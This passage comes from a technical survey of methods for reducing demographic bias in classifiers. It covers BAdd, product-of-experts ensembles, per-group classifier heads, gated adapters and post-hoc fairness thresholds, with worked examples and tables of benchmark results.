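The method also works better when b is added later in the network. In a digit classifier with four convolutional layers, trained at a 99% skew, accuracy was 98.1% when b was added after the fourth layer, 97.7% after the third, 85.8% after the second and 74.6% after the first. The last two are worse than ordinary training. Separability is guaranteed only if b is added just before the linear head. When b is added earlier, every layer after it learns to work with b in its input, but the final refit adjusts only the head.

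### Addition and concatenation

Zhang and colleagues concatenate their proxy feature with the encoding. When Sarridis and colleagues did the same with b, accuracy at a 99.9% skew fell from 91.7% to 36.5%. This is puzzling, because a linear head on the concatenated vectors computes

W₁h + W₂b + ρ

and addition is just the case in which W₁ = W₂. The concatenated version can therefore represent every solution that addition can, including the one that scored 91.7%.

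The supplement's explanation of the result also applies to addition. According to the supplement, if the head relies on b, it will do badly on test images with random backgrounds, and if it ignores b, training is no different from ordinary training. But BAdd is meant to make the head rely on b during training, which does harm at prediction only if the network still receives b. The supplement does not explain how the concatenated version handled b at prediction, so part of the 55-point difference could come from the test procedure.

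If the program dropped b in both versions, the difference must come from optimisation, which determines which of the many solutions that fit the training data the network reaches. The minimum-norm solution from the previous section does not explain the difference. When the image and the added vector carry equally strong signals, that solution leaves half of the effect on the image under concatenation, and also under addition if the two signals point in the same direction.

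The shared weights are a more likely reason. With addition, the head cannot reduce its use of b without also reducing its use of any part of h that points in the same directions. With concatenation, W₂ can stay small while W₁ and the encoder learn colour, which is easy for convolutional layers to detect. One could test this by fitting W₂ to b first, then training the encoder with W₂ fixed. If accuracy rose to around 90%, the problem would be that the head normally starts using b too late.

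This would also fit the results for proxy features. The naive proxy is concatenated and shares no weights, and the attractiveness network hardly used it until Zhang and colleagues added an objective that made the head respond to it. BAdd has no such objective.

The label-vector variant helps to separate the effect of how a vector is combined with h from the effect of what the vector contains. It replaces the attribute network with a fixed projection that turns the colour label into a vector of the same length as h, and adds this vector to h. With a linear head, this gives one offset per class for each colour, as with the naive proxy. At a 99.9% skew, adding this vector scored 65.4%, while concatenating the attribute network's vector scored 36.5%. On this dataset, how the vector was combined with h apparently mattered more than what it contained.

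The two versions that use addition still differed by 26 points, depending on the content added. Sarridis and colleagues explain this by the richer visual detail in the attribute network's output. The output's size could also explain it, because in the linear example a larger added signal takes over more of the effect. Testing a label vector rescaled to the magnitude of b would show which explanation is right, but the supplement doesn't include this comparison.

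### Bias-only ensembles

With a linear head, BAdd's scores split into two parts:

W(h + b) + ρ = (Wh + ρ) + Wb

The first part comes from the main network and the second from the attribute alone. BAdd is therefore related to the product of experts, the remedy that Mendelson and Belinkov tested on sentence pairs. The product of experts is so named because adding scores is equivalent to multiplying two sets of probabilities and rescaling the result. Its second expert is a *bias-only model*, which predicts the target from the shortcut alone.

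Suppose the only classes are 3 and 7, and an image shows a 3 on the colour usually found behind a 7. The main network gives "3" a probability of 90%, and the bias-only model gives it 1%. Multiplying their odds gives 9 × 1/99, or a probability of about 8%. The loss is high, so training pushes the main network to become much more confident about the shape. For a 3 on its usual colour, the bias-only model gives "3" a probability of 99%. The combined probability is then 99% even if the main network gives each class 50%, so training on this image barely changes the main network.

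In the usual product of experts, the designer trains the bias-only model to predict the target, then freezes it before training the main network. BAdd's attribute network predicts the colour instead, and W learns which digit goes with each colour while the encoder is training.

Two other ensembles give the main network more control over the bias-only model's influence. Learned-Mixin, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer introduced in 2019, computes

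softmax(log p + g(x) log q)

where p holds the main network's probabilities, q holds those of the bias-only model, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The main network chooses the positive number g(x) for each example. If it sets g(x) close to zero, the bias-only model has no effect and training is ordinary again, so one variant adds a penalty to prevent this.

Cadene and colleagues introduced RUBi in the same year for models that answer questions about pictures. Many of these questions have an obvious answer, such as "yellow" for the colour of a banana. During training, a branch that receives only the question produces a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, which multiplies the main network's scores. The other methods here add to the scores instead.

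Learned-Mixin and RUBi both did poorly on Biased-MNIST, scoring 10.5% and 10.6% at a 99.9% skew, about the same as guessing. At the two weaker skews, Learned-Mixin stayed close to ordinary training (91.5% against 90.8%, and 80.9% against 79.5%), as it would if g(x) were near zero. These scores are not a fair test of ensembles in general, because BAdd used the colour labels, while Sarridis and colleagues list Learned-Mixin and RUBi among the methods that don't need them.

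BAdd's connection with ensembles is a reason to be cautious about its encoder, because Mendelson and Belinkov's product of experts made the shortcut easier to detect in the encodings. BAdd's similarity test on digits suggests the opposite, but the paper reports no probe results to compare directly.

### Weighted attribute vectors and a gradient penalty

When there are several protected attributes, BAdd adds all of their vectors at full strength. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) proposes an extension, Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), which weights the vectors and then fine-tunes the network without them.

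The first stage trains one attribute encoder for each protected attribute. If bⱼ is the vector for attribute j, its weight is

αⱼ = exp(cos(h, bⱼ)) / Σₘ exp(cos(h, bₘ))

and the head receives

h′ = h + Σⱼ αⱼbⱼ

An attribute whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the image encoding therefore gets more weight. With a single attribute, the weight is always 1 and h′ is h + b, as in BAdd. Unlike BAdd's, the attribute encoders train alongside the main network, and the task loss changes them too. They could learn something about the target, which the classifier would lose when the second stage discards the encoders.

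The weights differ little in practice. The supplement to *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* reports average cosines of 0.48 and 0.58 for digits with two linked colours, one in the background and one in the digit. These give weights of about 0.475 and 0.525, so the first stage adds roughly the average of the two vectors. In the table that tests each component, the first stage alone scores the same as BAdd in every column, so the table provides no evidence that the weighting helps.

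The second stage drops the attribute vectors from the head's input and trains the encoder and head on h. It also computes the part of each attribute vector that is perpendicular to h,

lⱼ = bⱼ − (h·bⱼ / ‖h‖²) h

and minimises

L + λ Σⱼ (∇ₕL · lⱼ)²

Here L is the task loss, ∇ₕL is its gradient with respect to the encoding, and λ is 0.01. The added term is large when moving the encoding slightly in the direction lⱼ would change the loss a lot.

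Dwivedi and colleagues write that this enforces "provable invariance" to all known attributes. Invariance would mean that a prediction stays the same when the attribute changes. Training only reduces the penalty, which has a weight of 0.01, so it cannot guarantee invariance, and a network can rely heavily on the attribute even when the penalty is very small. Suppose there are two classes and moving the encoding by lⱼ changes the score by 5. The gradient in that direction has a size of 5(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The penalty is 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025 for an image with p = 0.99, and 0.01 × 4.5² ≈ 0.2 for one with p = 0.1. A network that relies on colour therefore receives almost no penalty on images that follow the skew, and it can reduce the penalty further by becoming more confident.

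The penalty also does not apply to any part of bⱼ that is parallel to h, which is the part that the encoding and the attribute vector have in common. At a 99% skew, one of the average cosines was 0.70, so the penalty does not apply to about half of that vector's squared length (0.70² = 0.49).

The two propositions in the supplement do not fill the gap, because they concern the first stage and both have errors. The first gives a formula in which the weights αⱼ push h away from the attribute vectors. With one attribute, the weight is constant and can't push h, but the formula still contains a push. The second concludes that at the optimum, h is on average perpendicular to every attribute vector. Its proof assumes that the gradient at h′ is zero, which makes each term of the equation zero whatever the angle, so the proof establishes nothing about the angle. Dwivedi and colleagues write that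 the cosines are near zero by the end of the first stage, but the averages they report range from 0.48 to 0.70 and rise with the skew.

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the two-colour digits, but the penalty made a clear difference only at the 99% skew. At a 95% skew, BAdd scored 89.0%, fine-tuning without any penalty 91.3%, and the full method 91.5%. At 99%, the figures were 69.5%, 70.7% and 74.6%.

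The supplement also compares the average encodings of images with different colours. At a 99% skew, their cosine similarity was 0.67 after both ordinary training and the first stage, and 0.77 after the second stage. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the first stage mainly changes the head. This is hard to reconcile with BAdd's similarity of 0.973, because the first stage differs little from BAdd. But the BAdd test compared recoloured versions of the same digit, whereas the supplement's colour groups may also differ in their digits, which would lower the similarity even if the encoder ignored colour.

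## Separate classifier outputs for each group

With a linear head, a vector that depends only on the group label shifts every score in a group by a fixed amount. Domain-independent training, which Wang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10S and CelebA, instead gives each group its own complete head on a shared encoder. At prediction, the program sums the heads' scores for each class, so it does not need a group label.

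### Training one head per group

Training on each photograph has three steps:

1. The shared encoder turns the photograph into its encoding.
2. The head for that person's group computes the class scores. The other heads play no part.
3. The task loss changes that head and the encoder.

In the hair-colour example, one head learns only from women and the other only from men. Gender does not vary among the women, so it cannot help the women's head distinguish blond women from the rest. That head's constant term can account for the fact that about 24% of women are blond, and the men's head has its own constant term for the 2% of men who are blond.

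A linear head with a concatenated proxy feature has a separate constant for each group but only one set of weights on the encoding. Domain-independent training gives each group its own weights as well. If the heads are linear, averaging their scores gives the same result as averaging their weights and constants, so a designer can merge the heads into one after training.

Proxy features cause the same identification problem with separate heads. Suppose again that a unit g in the encoding equals +1 for every female face and −1 for every male face, and that fitting the skew requires raising women's scores by 1 and lowering men's by 1. The women's head can add its 1 through the constant or through the weight on g, because both have the same effect on every woman. If each head splits its adjustment evenly, both give g a weight of 0.5. Averaging the heads cancels the constants but not the weights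 on g, so half of the gender effect remains. Only experiments can show how much remains in a real network.

### Why adding scores gives a geometric mean

Let s₀(c) and s₁(c) be the two heads' scores for class c, and P₀(c) and P₁(c) the corresponding probabilities. Since P_b(c) = exp(s_b(c)) / Z_b, where Z_b is the sum of the exponentials over all classes,

s₀(c) + s₁(c) = log[P₀(c) P₁(c)] + log(Z₀Z₁)

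The last term is the same for every class, so the class with the highest total score also has the highest product of probabilities, and therefore the highest geometric mean.

An invented example shows why this helps. Cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, but 95% of the cats are in colour and 95% of the dogs are in greyscale. The shapes in a new image are three times as likely for a cat as for a dog. The colour head multiplies these 3 to 1 odds by 19, the ratio of cats to dogs among the colour training images, and gives "cat" a probability of 98%. The greyscale head divides the odds by 19 and gives "cat" a probability of 14%.

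Using the head for the image's known group would make the answer depend on whether the image is in colour. Averaging the two probabilities gives 56%, which understates the evidence. The geometric mean of the two odds is √(57 × 3/19) = 3, or a probability of 75%, which is what the shapes alone support.

The skew cancels exactly here because it is equal and opposite in the two groups, as it is in CIFAR-10S. In CelebA, blond people are a minority of both genders, so the summed scores are still biased towards "not blond", as the intervention feature is. A designer can remove this bias by dividing each head's probability for a class by that class's share of the group's training examples. Wang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10S, both when using only the known group's head and when combining the two heads.

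### A joint classifier corrected for the skew

Wang and colleagues also trained a single classifier with an output for every combination of class and group, such as "colour cat" and "greyscale cat". CIFAR-10S needs 20 such outputs. The program corrects them with

P_balanced(c, b | x) ∝ P_train(c, b | x) / P_train(c, b)

and then adds up the outputs for each class. Every common combination makes up 9.5% of the training images and every rare one 0.5%, so the correction gives rare combinations 19 times more weight relative to common ones. For the cat in the example, a colour image's odds of 57 to 1 return to 3 to 1.

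The correction assumes, like the Bayesian argument of Zhang and colleagues, that images of a given class and group differ only in number. If every probability were exact, the corrected joint classifier, the corrected head for the known group and the summed heads would all give 75% in this example. Any difference between them on real images comes from errors in the networks' probability estimates.

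Wang and colleagues expected the joint classifier to learn an unnecessary boundary between colour and greyscale cats. Its loss also penalises uncertainty about the group, even when the class is obvious.

### Results on CIFAR-10S

The bias score has the same meaning as in the adversarial experiments, and lower is better.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 0.074 |
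| Oversampling | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Joint classifier, corrected | 90.3% | 0.040 |
| Separate heads, known group's head only | 88.9% | 0.069 |
| Separate heads, summed scores | 92.0% | 0.004 |

The joint classifier's accuracy was only 87.3% without the correction, so most of its benefit comes from this division, which requires no further training. The extra outputs do not explain the improvement, since averaging the predictions of two ordinary networks gave 89.6% accuracy, and five gave 90.0%.

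The known group's head does poorly even after correction because it trained on so few examples of some classes. The colour head trained on 4,750 images of each mostly coloured class but only 250 of each of the others, and the greyscale head had the opposite imbalance. When the two heads' scores are added, each class's total includes a score from the head that trained on many images of that class. This works only if the greyscale head can also classify colour images, on which it never trained, and the results suggest that it can. The bias score of 0.004 suggests that little of the colour effect remained in the merged weights.

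The summed heads do not fully solve the problem, as they scored 92.4% on colour test images, compared with 95.1% for a network trained entirely on colour images. In four other versions of the benchmark, which replaced greyscale with cropping, one of two levels of blurring, or pictures from ImageNet, the summed heads beat ordinary training by 3.8 to 6.2 points.

### CelebA and the oversampling result

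For CelebA, Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognise 39 attributes at once and evaluated them on 34. They calculated average precision with the gender weights described earlier, then averaged it over the 34 attributes. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it. Bias amplification is calculated for the gender that has an attribute more often. It is that gender's share of the photographs the classifier assigns to the attribute, minus its share of the photographs that have it. A negative value means the predictions are more evenly divided between the genders than the labels are.

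| Method | Weighted average precision | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial removal | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| Separate heads, known group's head only | 73.8% | 0.009 |
| Separate heads, summed scores | 76.3% | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6% | −0.061 |

Separate heads beat adversarial removal by 4.4 points, but oversampling did even better on both measures. Oversampling shows the network examples of rare combinations more often until the training data look balanced, or equivalently gives those examples more weight in the loss. Like separate heads, it uses group labels only in training. It doesn't require changing the network or neutralising a channel.

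This weakens the general case for conditioning. Conditioning outperforms adversarial removal, which shows that hiding the attribute hurts the classifier, but a designer can respond by rebalancing the data instead of supplying the attribute. A new conditioning method therefore needs to be compared with oversampling as well as with adversarial removal.

The case for separate heads is stronger when the skew is severe. Separate heads beat oversampling on all five versions of CIFAR-10S, and on three of them oversampling did worse than ordinary training. On the ImageNet version, oversampling scored 78.6%, against 79.4% for ordinary training and 83.5% for separate heads. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the network sees the same few rare images repeatedly. Oversampling's score on CIFAR-10S fell from 89.1% to 79.2% without random cropping and flipping, which make the repeated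 copies differ, and this supports their explanation.

Wang and colleagues suggest that oversampling suits large datasets with mild skew and similar groups. To balance a 95-5 skew, each rare image has to appear 19 times as often as a common one, but at CelebA's average skew of 80-20, four times is enough. Blond hair is harder to balance, since matching the number of blond men to non-blond men would require about 48 copies of each image of a blond man. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results and did not vary the skew on faces. The CelebA figures also come from single training runs, so there is no margin of error for oversampling's 1.3-point lead.

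Neither method has shown a clear advantage on medical images. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including separate heads and oversampling, on ten datasets of X-rays, scans and photographs. Across more than 7,000 trained models, no alternative was significantly better than ordinary training.

However, two of their three main measures were the worst group's AUROC and the difference between the groups' AUROCs. Both depend only on the order of scores within each group, so they do not change when a group-wide offset is removed, which is a large part of what summing the heads should achieve. Zong and colleagues also list a spurious correlation as a source of bias in only three of the ten datasets. Their result is good evidence that separate heads do not fix every kind of group difference, but weaker evidence about the skew that the method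 targets.

### Small groups and combinations of attributes

Each head is trained on only one group's photographs, so it has less data than the encoder, which is trained on all of them. Dividing people by several attributes leaves even less data for each head. Two genders, five races and three age bands make 30 groups, so a dataset the size of UTKFace would provide an average of about 670 photographs per head, across all classes.

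Summing the scores also weights every head equally, which cancels the skew but adds noise. Suppose that a head's error variance is inversely proportional to its number of training photographs, and that two heads make independent errors. If one trained on 9,000 photographs and the other on 1,000, their variances are in the ratio 1 to 9, and the average of their scores has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5 times that of the large group's head. This is much lower than the variance of the small group's head alone, but higher than that of using the large group's head for everyone.

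Mazumder and colleagues also trained on 5% of CIFAR-10S, which left only about 12 images in each rare combination of class and colour. Separate heads scored 48.5% when only the known group's head was used and 58.8% when the heads' scores were summed, compared with 41.6% for ordinary training and 51.7% for oversampling. The shortage of data increased the lead of separate heads over ordinary training, probably because the ordinary network relied on colour even more.

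On 5% of CelebA, Mazumder and colleagues report a weighted average precision of 65.7% for summed scores and 65.3% for ordinary training, a gain of only 0.4 points compared with 1.6 on the full dataset. When the skew is milder, there is less bias to remove, and the harm from dividing the data can cancel the benefit.

### Decoupled classifiers

Wang and colleagues took the idea of separate heads from *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017). Dwork and colleagues train a separate classifier for each group and use the known group label to choose between them at prediction. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they aim to give each group a classifier that suits it, and they assume that using the attribute is legal and ethical.

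Their main example has one feature that predicts the outcome perfectly, but in opposite directions in the two groups. No single linear classifier can be more than 50% accurate on both groups at once, even if it receives the group label, because it has only one weight for the feature. Two separate classifiers, one for each group, make no mistakes. Summing their scores, however, would cancel the feature's weights of +1 and −1. Summed heads therefore depend on the groups having similar decision rules, but decoupling is most useful when the rules differ.

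For each group, the algorithm trains several classifiers that give different numbers of positive answers. It then chooses the combination with the lowest joint loss, in which the designer sets the relative importance of accuracy and group differences. To help small groups, it also trains each classifier on the other groups' data at a reduced weight.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on several dozen public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no column in place of a protected attribute. When the decoupled classifiers did not borrow data, a single classifier with the attribute as an input did significantly better on a number of the datasets. They also warn that some jurisdictions prohibit treating groups differently in decisions such as hiring, and that it is unclear how finely to subdivide people.

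### Layers that adapt to the group

Later methods share most of the network and let the group label change a small part of it. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2020) uses this approach to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The group label selects a set of channel weights and a mask that multiplies the network's image filters. If the groups' masks in a layer become similar enough during training, the method replaces them with their average, so only layers that benefit from adapting keep separate masks.

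Average accuracy over four racial groups rose from 94.64% to 95.21%, and the standard deviation between groups fell from 1.11 to 0.58 points. When another network estimated the race labels, the figures were 94.94% and 0.79 points. With random labels they were 94.50% and 1.03 points, so most of the benefit depended on having informative race labels.

*FairAdaBN* (2023) changes less of the network. Batch normalisation layers standardise the values in each channel, then multiply them by one learned number and add another. The method gives each group its own pair of these numbers, while all groups share the same convolutional filters.

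In *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a small network to turn a patient's attributes, such as age and sex, into adjustments to the weights of a shared diagnostic network, instead of using fixed groups. Because the small network learns from all patients, it can handle continuous values and combinations of attributes that few patients share. Generating every weight adjustment separately took 184 million parameters and gave 51.8% accuracy on a set of skin photographs. Building the adjustments from small matrices took 2.5 million parameters and gave 56.3%, compared with 53.6% for separate models for each group and 52.2% for ordinary training.

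The method's largest improvement came on another skin dataset, where accuracy rose from 66.1% to 72.6%. But the attributes in that dataset included the size of the lesion and whether it bled, so much of the improvement may come from this medical information rather than from adapting to demographic groups.

In a mixture of experts, a router sends each part of the input to a few of several specialised subnetworks. *DuetMoE* (2026) uses the group label to choose a router, while all groups share the same experts. Group-specific paths can also develop unintentionally. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026) reports that, when some groups are rare in training, an ordinary router begins to sort people by the protected attribute and sends each group mostly to a few experts. To counter this, it gives rare groups more weight and penalises routing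 that lets one group monopolise an expert.

| Method | What differs between groups | Group label needed at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Heads, then summed | No |
| Dwork and colleagues | Whole classifiers | Yes |
| Gong and colleagues | Filter masks and channel weights | Yes, recorded or estimated |
| *FairAdaBN* | Scale and shift in normalisation layers | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Adjustments to layer weights | Yes, as patient attributes |
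| *DuetMoE* | Router to shared experts | Yes |

The methods that need the group label at prediction deliberately let the attribute affect the result. This can be right in medicine, where age or skin type may change what a disease looks like, but not when the aim is to predict hair colour without using gender. A designer could average the outputs over the groups, as Lindholm and colleagues do with insurance prices, but would have to run the network once per group.

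Some recent adapters and prompts use group labels to suppress the attribute instead. *FairNVT* (2026) adds two small trainable modules to a frozen image network, one for the task and one for the protected attribute. Its training losses push the two modules' encodings apart and penalise differences between the groups' predictions. *Mitigating Group-Level Fairness Disparities in Federated Visual Language Models* (2025) adds prompts, which are trainable vectors that the network processes along with the image. Each prompt represents a category such as gender, race or age, and training uses them to suppress demographic signals in the encoding. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) found that most prompt methods for reducing bias work on the text side of models that combine text and images, or on the alignment between the two, rather than inside the image encoder.

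## Choosing the attribute's influence at prediction

Proxy features and Train Then Mask switch the attribute off completely at prediction. Some operators would prefer a setting in between. A regulator may tighten the permitted difference between groups after a system is in use, or a hospital may want a diagnosis to take some account of age. Several methods offer a graded setting. Depending on the method, it controls how much the attribute changes a score, how much information about the attribute the encoding keeps, or how far apart the groups' results may be.

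### Between a person's own proxy and the average

Let p_b be the proxy feature for a person's group, p̄ the average of the groups' proxies (the intervention feature), and γ a number that the operator chooses. The natural graded version gives each person the vector

p(γ) = (1 − γ) p̄ + γ p_b

At γ = 0 everyone gets the average of the two proxy vectors, and at γ = 1 everyone gets the vector used for their gender in training. If one gender's vector is 100 zeros and the other's is 100 ones, γ = 0.4 gives the first gender 100 copies of 0.3 and the second 100 copies of 0.7.

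With a linear head, the score for class c is

w_c·f(x) + v_c·p̄ + γ v_c·(p_b − p̄) + constant

where w_c and v_c are the head's weights on the encoding and the proxy. The group label enters only through the third term, which grows in proportion to γ. Take the earlier photograph with a score of 0.5 for "blond", to which the proxy adds 1 for women and −1 for men:

| γ | Score if a woman | Score if a man | Probability if a woman | Probability if a man |
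|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 82% | 38% |

Changing γ doesn't alter the order within each group, but the predicted classes change less evenly than the scores. Here, gender determines the class of photographs whose own score lies between −γ and γ, so the effect of a small change in γ depends on how many photographs are close to the boundary.

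Every setting except γ = 0 requires p_b, so the operator needs every person's group label at prediction. Without labels, the operator can only give everyone the same vector, such as one whose 100 entries are all 0.3 instead of 0.5. With two classes and a linear head, this shifts every score by the same amount, which is equivalent to changing the threshold.

Changing γ also affects only the part of gender's influence that passes through the proxy. In the earlier linear model, where the face has weight u and the proxy weight v, the genders' scores differ by 2(u + γv). With an even split (u = v = 0.5), half the difference remains at γ = 0, and only γ = −1, which gives each person the other gender's proxy, removes it. Setting γ = −1 uses the real group label at prediction to offset influence that arrives by another path, like the cancellation in Kilbertus and colleagues' example of a person's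 name.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues sets γ to 0 for everyone, so the graded version is an extrapolation from their method. How much it can change predictions depends on proxy dependence, which in the naive version was 0.26 for blond hair but only 0.01 for attractiveness. Moving from the average vector to a person's own would change the probability by about half the proxy dependence, so adjusting γ would have almost no effect on the attractiveness task. The active version has higher proxy dependence, so adjusting γ should change its predictions more.

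### One threshold for everyone

Train Then Mask already has a control, the constant τ that it adds to every score. Ghili and colleagues varied τ on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS and plotted accuracy against the group gap. Some values of τ were worse than another value on both measures, and the rest form a curve from which the operator can choose. The attribute has no direct influence on the score at any τ. Varying τ changes how many people get a "yes", which in turn changes the group gap.

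A smaller gap in pass rates is not always an improvement. Suppose that scores in two groups follow normal distributions with means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, 69% of the first group and 31% of the second pass, a gap of 38 points. With a cut-off of 2, 16% and 2% pass, a gap of 14 points. The gap is smaller, but members of the first group are now seven times as likely to pass as members of the second, up from about twice as likely.

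### Gated adapters

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, built a control that works gradually and needs no group label at prediction. For classification, it uses adversarial removal instead of supplying the attribute. A small gating network follows each block of a language model. For every number in the block's output, it computes a value x and multiplies the number by

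1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

where ω is the operator's setting, from 0 to 1. At ω = 0 every gate equals 1 and the output passes through unchanged. At ω = 1 the formula is an ordinary sigmoid, so a gate with x = −2 lets through 12% of its number. At ω = 0.5, the same gate lets through 48%.

Training alternates between two steps. The first trains the main network on the task with the gates open. The second freezes that network, sets ω to 1, and trains the gates to preserve task accuracy while preventing an adversary from recovering the attribute. Training never uses an intermediate value of ω, so the model's behavior between 0 and 1 is interpolated.

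The classification tests used text. After training, Masoudian and colleagues fitted new probes to recover the attribute from the encodings. These are the results for BERT-Base, a standard language model, without any debiasing and with the gates at full strength:

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy: ordinary / gated | Probe accuracy: ordinary / gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 84.6% / 85.0% | 67.3% / 58.7% |
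| Hateful or abusive tweets | Race | 81.0% / 81.0% | 92.9% / 67.5% |
| Tweets that mention a user | Gender | 93.6% / 93.8% | 69.6% / 55.3% |
| Tweets that mention a user | Age, five groups | 93.6% / 93.8% | 42.3% / 21.3% |

Guessing would score 50% for gender and race and 20% for age. Probe accuracy fell continuously as ω rose, while task performance dropped only slightly. But race was still easy to detect at the strongest setting, so raising ω does not fully remove the attribute.

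A second test, on search results, measures how each step affects neutrality and relevance. The neutrality score, which has a maximum of 1, depends on how many gendered words appear in the top ten results. The relevance score depends on how high the first relevant result ranks.

| ω | Neutrality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.903 | 0.234 |
| 0.4 | 0.917 | 0.227 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.168 |

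An ordinary network retrained to reach a neutrality of 0.972 had a relevance of only 0.079. The first step gained 2.0 units of neutrality for each unit of relevance lost and the last step gained 0.7, although Masoudian and colleagues describe the control as linear. An operator who stops at 0.8 gets more than half of the total gain in neutrality with well under half of the total loss in relevance.

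### A limit set before training

In Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, the designer chooses the limit before training. An encoder turns a person's record x and group label u into an encoding z, and training looks for

max I(x; z | u) subject to I(z; u) < ε

I denotes mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. The encoding z should therefore describe the person as fully as possible while containing at most ε of information about the group. A second network reconstructs x from z and the group label u. Because this network receives u directly, z does not have to carry it. Proxy features rely on the same reasoning.

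Each value of ε needs its own training run. The penalty's weight rises whenever the encoding exceeds the limit, so the designer does not have to find the right weight by trial and error. One run per limit gave more informative encodings than a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights.

A limit such as ε = 0.10 needs translating, even though Song and colleagues call these limits interpretable by non-experts. With natural logarithms and two equally common groups, it means that no classifier can guess the group from z with more than 72% accuracy. The limit can also be exceeded, because the tighter of their two estimates of I(z; u) comes from an adversary and is a true upper bound only if that adversary is the best possible. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers showed that a trained adversary can be far from the best. The other estimate is always an upper bound, but constraining it also restricts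 useful information.

### Group cut-offs that change after training

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, let the operator name the largest acceptable statistical parity gap, δ, after training. The program then gives each group its own cut-off. If p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, a person needs a predicted probability above

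½ + t/(2p₁) in group 1, or ½ − t/(2p₀) in group 0

and a quick search finds the t closest to zero that keeps the gap within δ. With equal groups and t = 0.1, the cut-offs are 60% and 40%.

An earlier method, FairBayes, applies the same cut-offs to ordinary networks. The new part is a training objective that prepares the scores for later adjustment. Suppose the strictest limit requires a cut-off of 60% for group 1. A member with a probability of 58% gets a "no", although "yes" would be right 58% of the time. Relaxing the limit slightly changes that "no" to a "yes" and gains 58 − 42 = 16 points of expected accuracy for this person. Someone at 51% gains only 2 points, and only after a much larger relaxation. Sakata and Fukuchi prove that the total gain from relaxing the limit is the average of such terms, so they add a penalty that moves scores between 50% and the strictest cut-off towards that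 cut-off. The theorem does not cover the effect on accuracy at the strictest limit, so experiments must test whether the whole trade-off improves.

The experiments covered ten settings on each of four datasets, with results averaged over five runs. The targets were attractiveness in CelebA, an age of at least 30 in UTKFace, income in Adult and reoffending in COMPAS. The protected attribute was race in COMPAS and gender in the other three. The table gives each method's hypervolume, which is the area its combinations of accuracy and group gap cover on a normalised chart. A larger area is better. YOTO takes the desired trade-off as an extra input to the network, while EPO and FairBiNN need a new network for every setting.

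| Dataset | Sakata and Fukuchi | FairBayes | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

The method beat both other adjustable methods on every dataset, most clearly on CelebA. Sakata and Fukuchi describe its lead over FairBayes on Adult as consistent across runs, but their reported mean and quartiles imply that FairBayes did better in at least one of the five. Training on CelebA took about 50 minutes, compared with 30 for FairBayes. Finding new cut-offs afterwards took about 0.05 seconds, whereas retraining EPO for one new setting took 76 minutes. The method handles only two groups and two classes and does not yet cover equalized odds.

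This control works in the opposite direction from γ. A stricter limit on the gap moves the cut-offs further apart, so making the groups' results more alike increases the group label's effect on individual decisions.

### Which methods need group labels

*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) proposes the only method in the table below that uses no group labels at all.

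| Method | What the operator can set after training | Group labels in training | Group label at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy feature, replaced by the average | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Proxy feature, graded by γ | Difference in scores | Yes | Yes |
| BAdd | Nothing | Yes, possibly in another dataset | No |
| Separate heads with summed scores | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Train Then Mask | One threshold for everyone | Yes | No |
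| Lindholm and colleagues' insurance network | Weights of the groups' prices | For some customers | No |
| Gated adapters for classification | Information in the encoding | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | Gap in positive rates | Yes | Yes |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Nothing | No | No |

### Noisy labels

Group labels are often wrong, sometimes deliberately. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) considers people who protect their privacy by randomising the group they report. With two groups, each person reports their true group with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), where ε now measures how much the answer reveals. At ε = 1, about 73% of the labels are correct.

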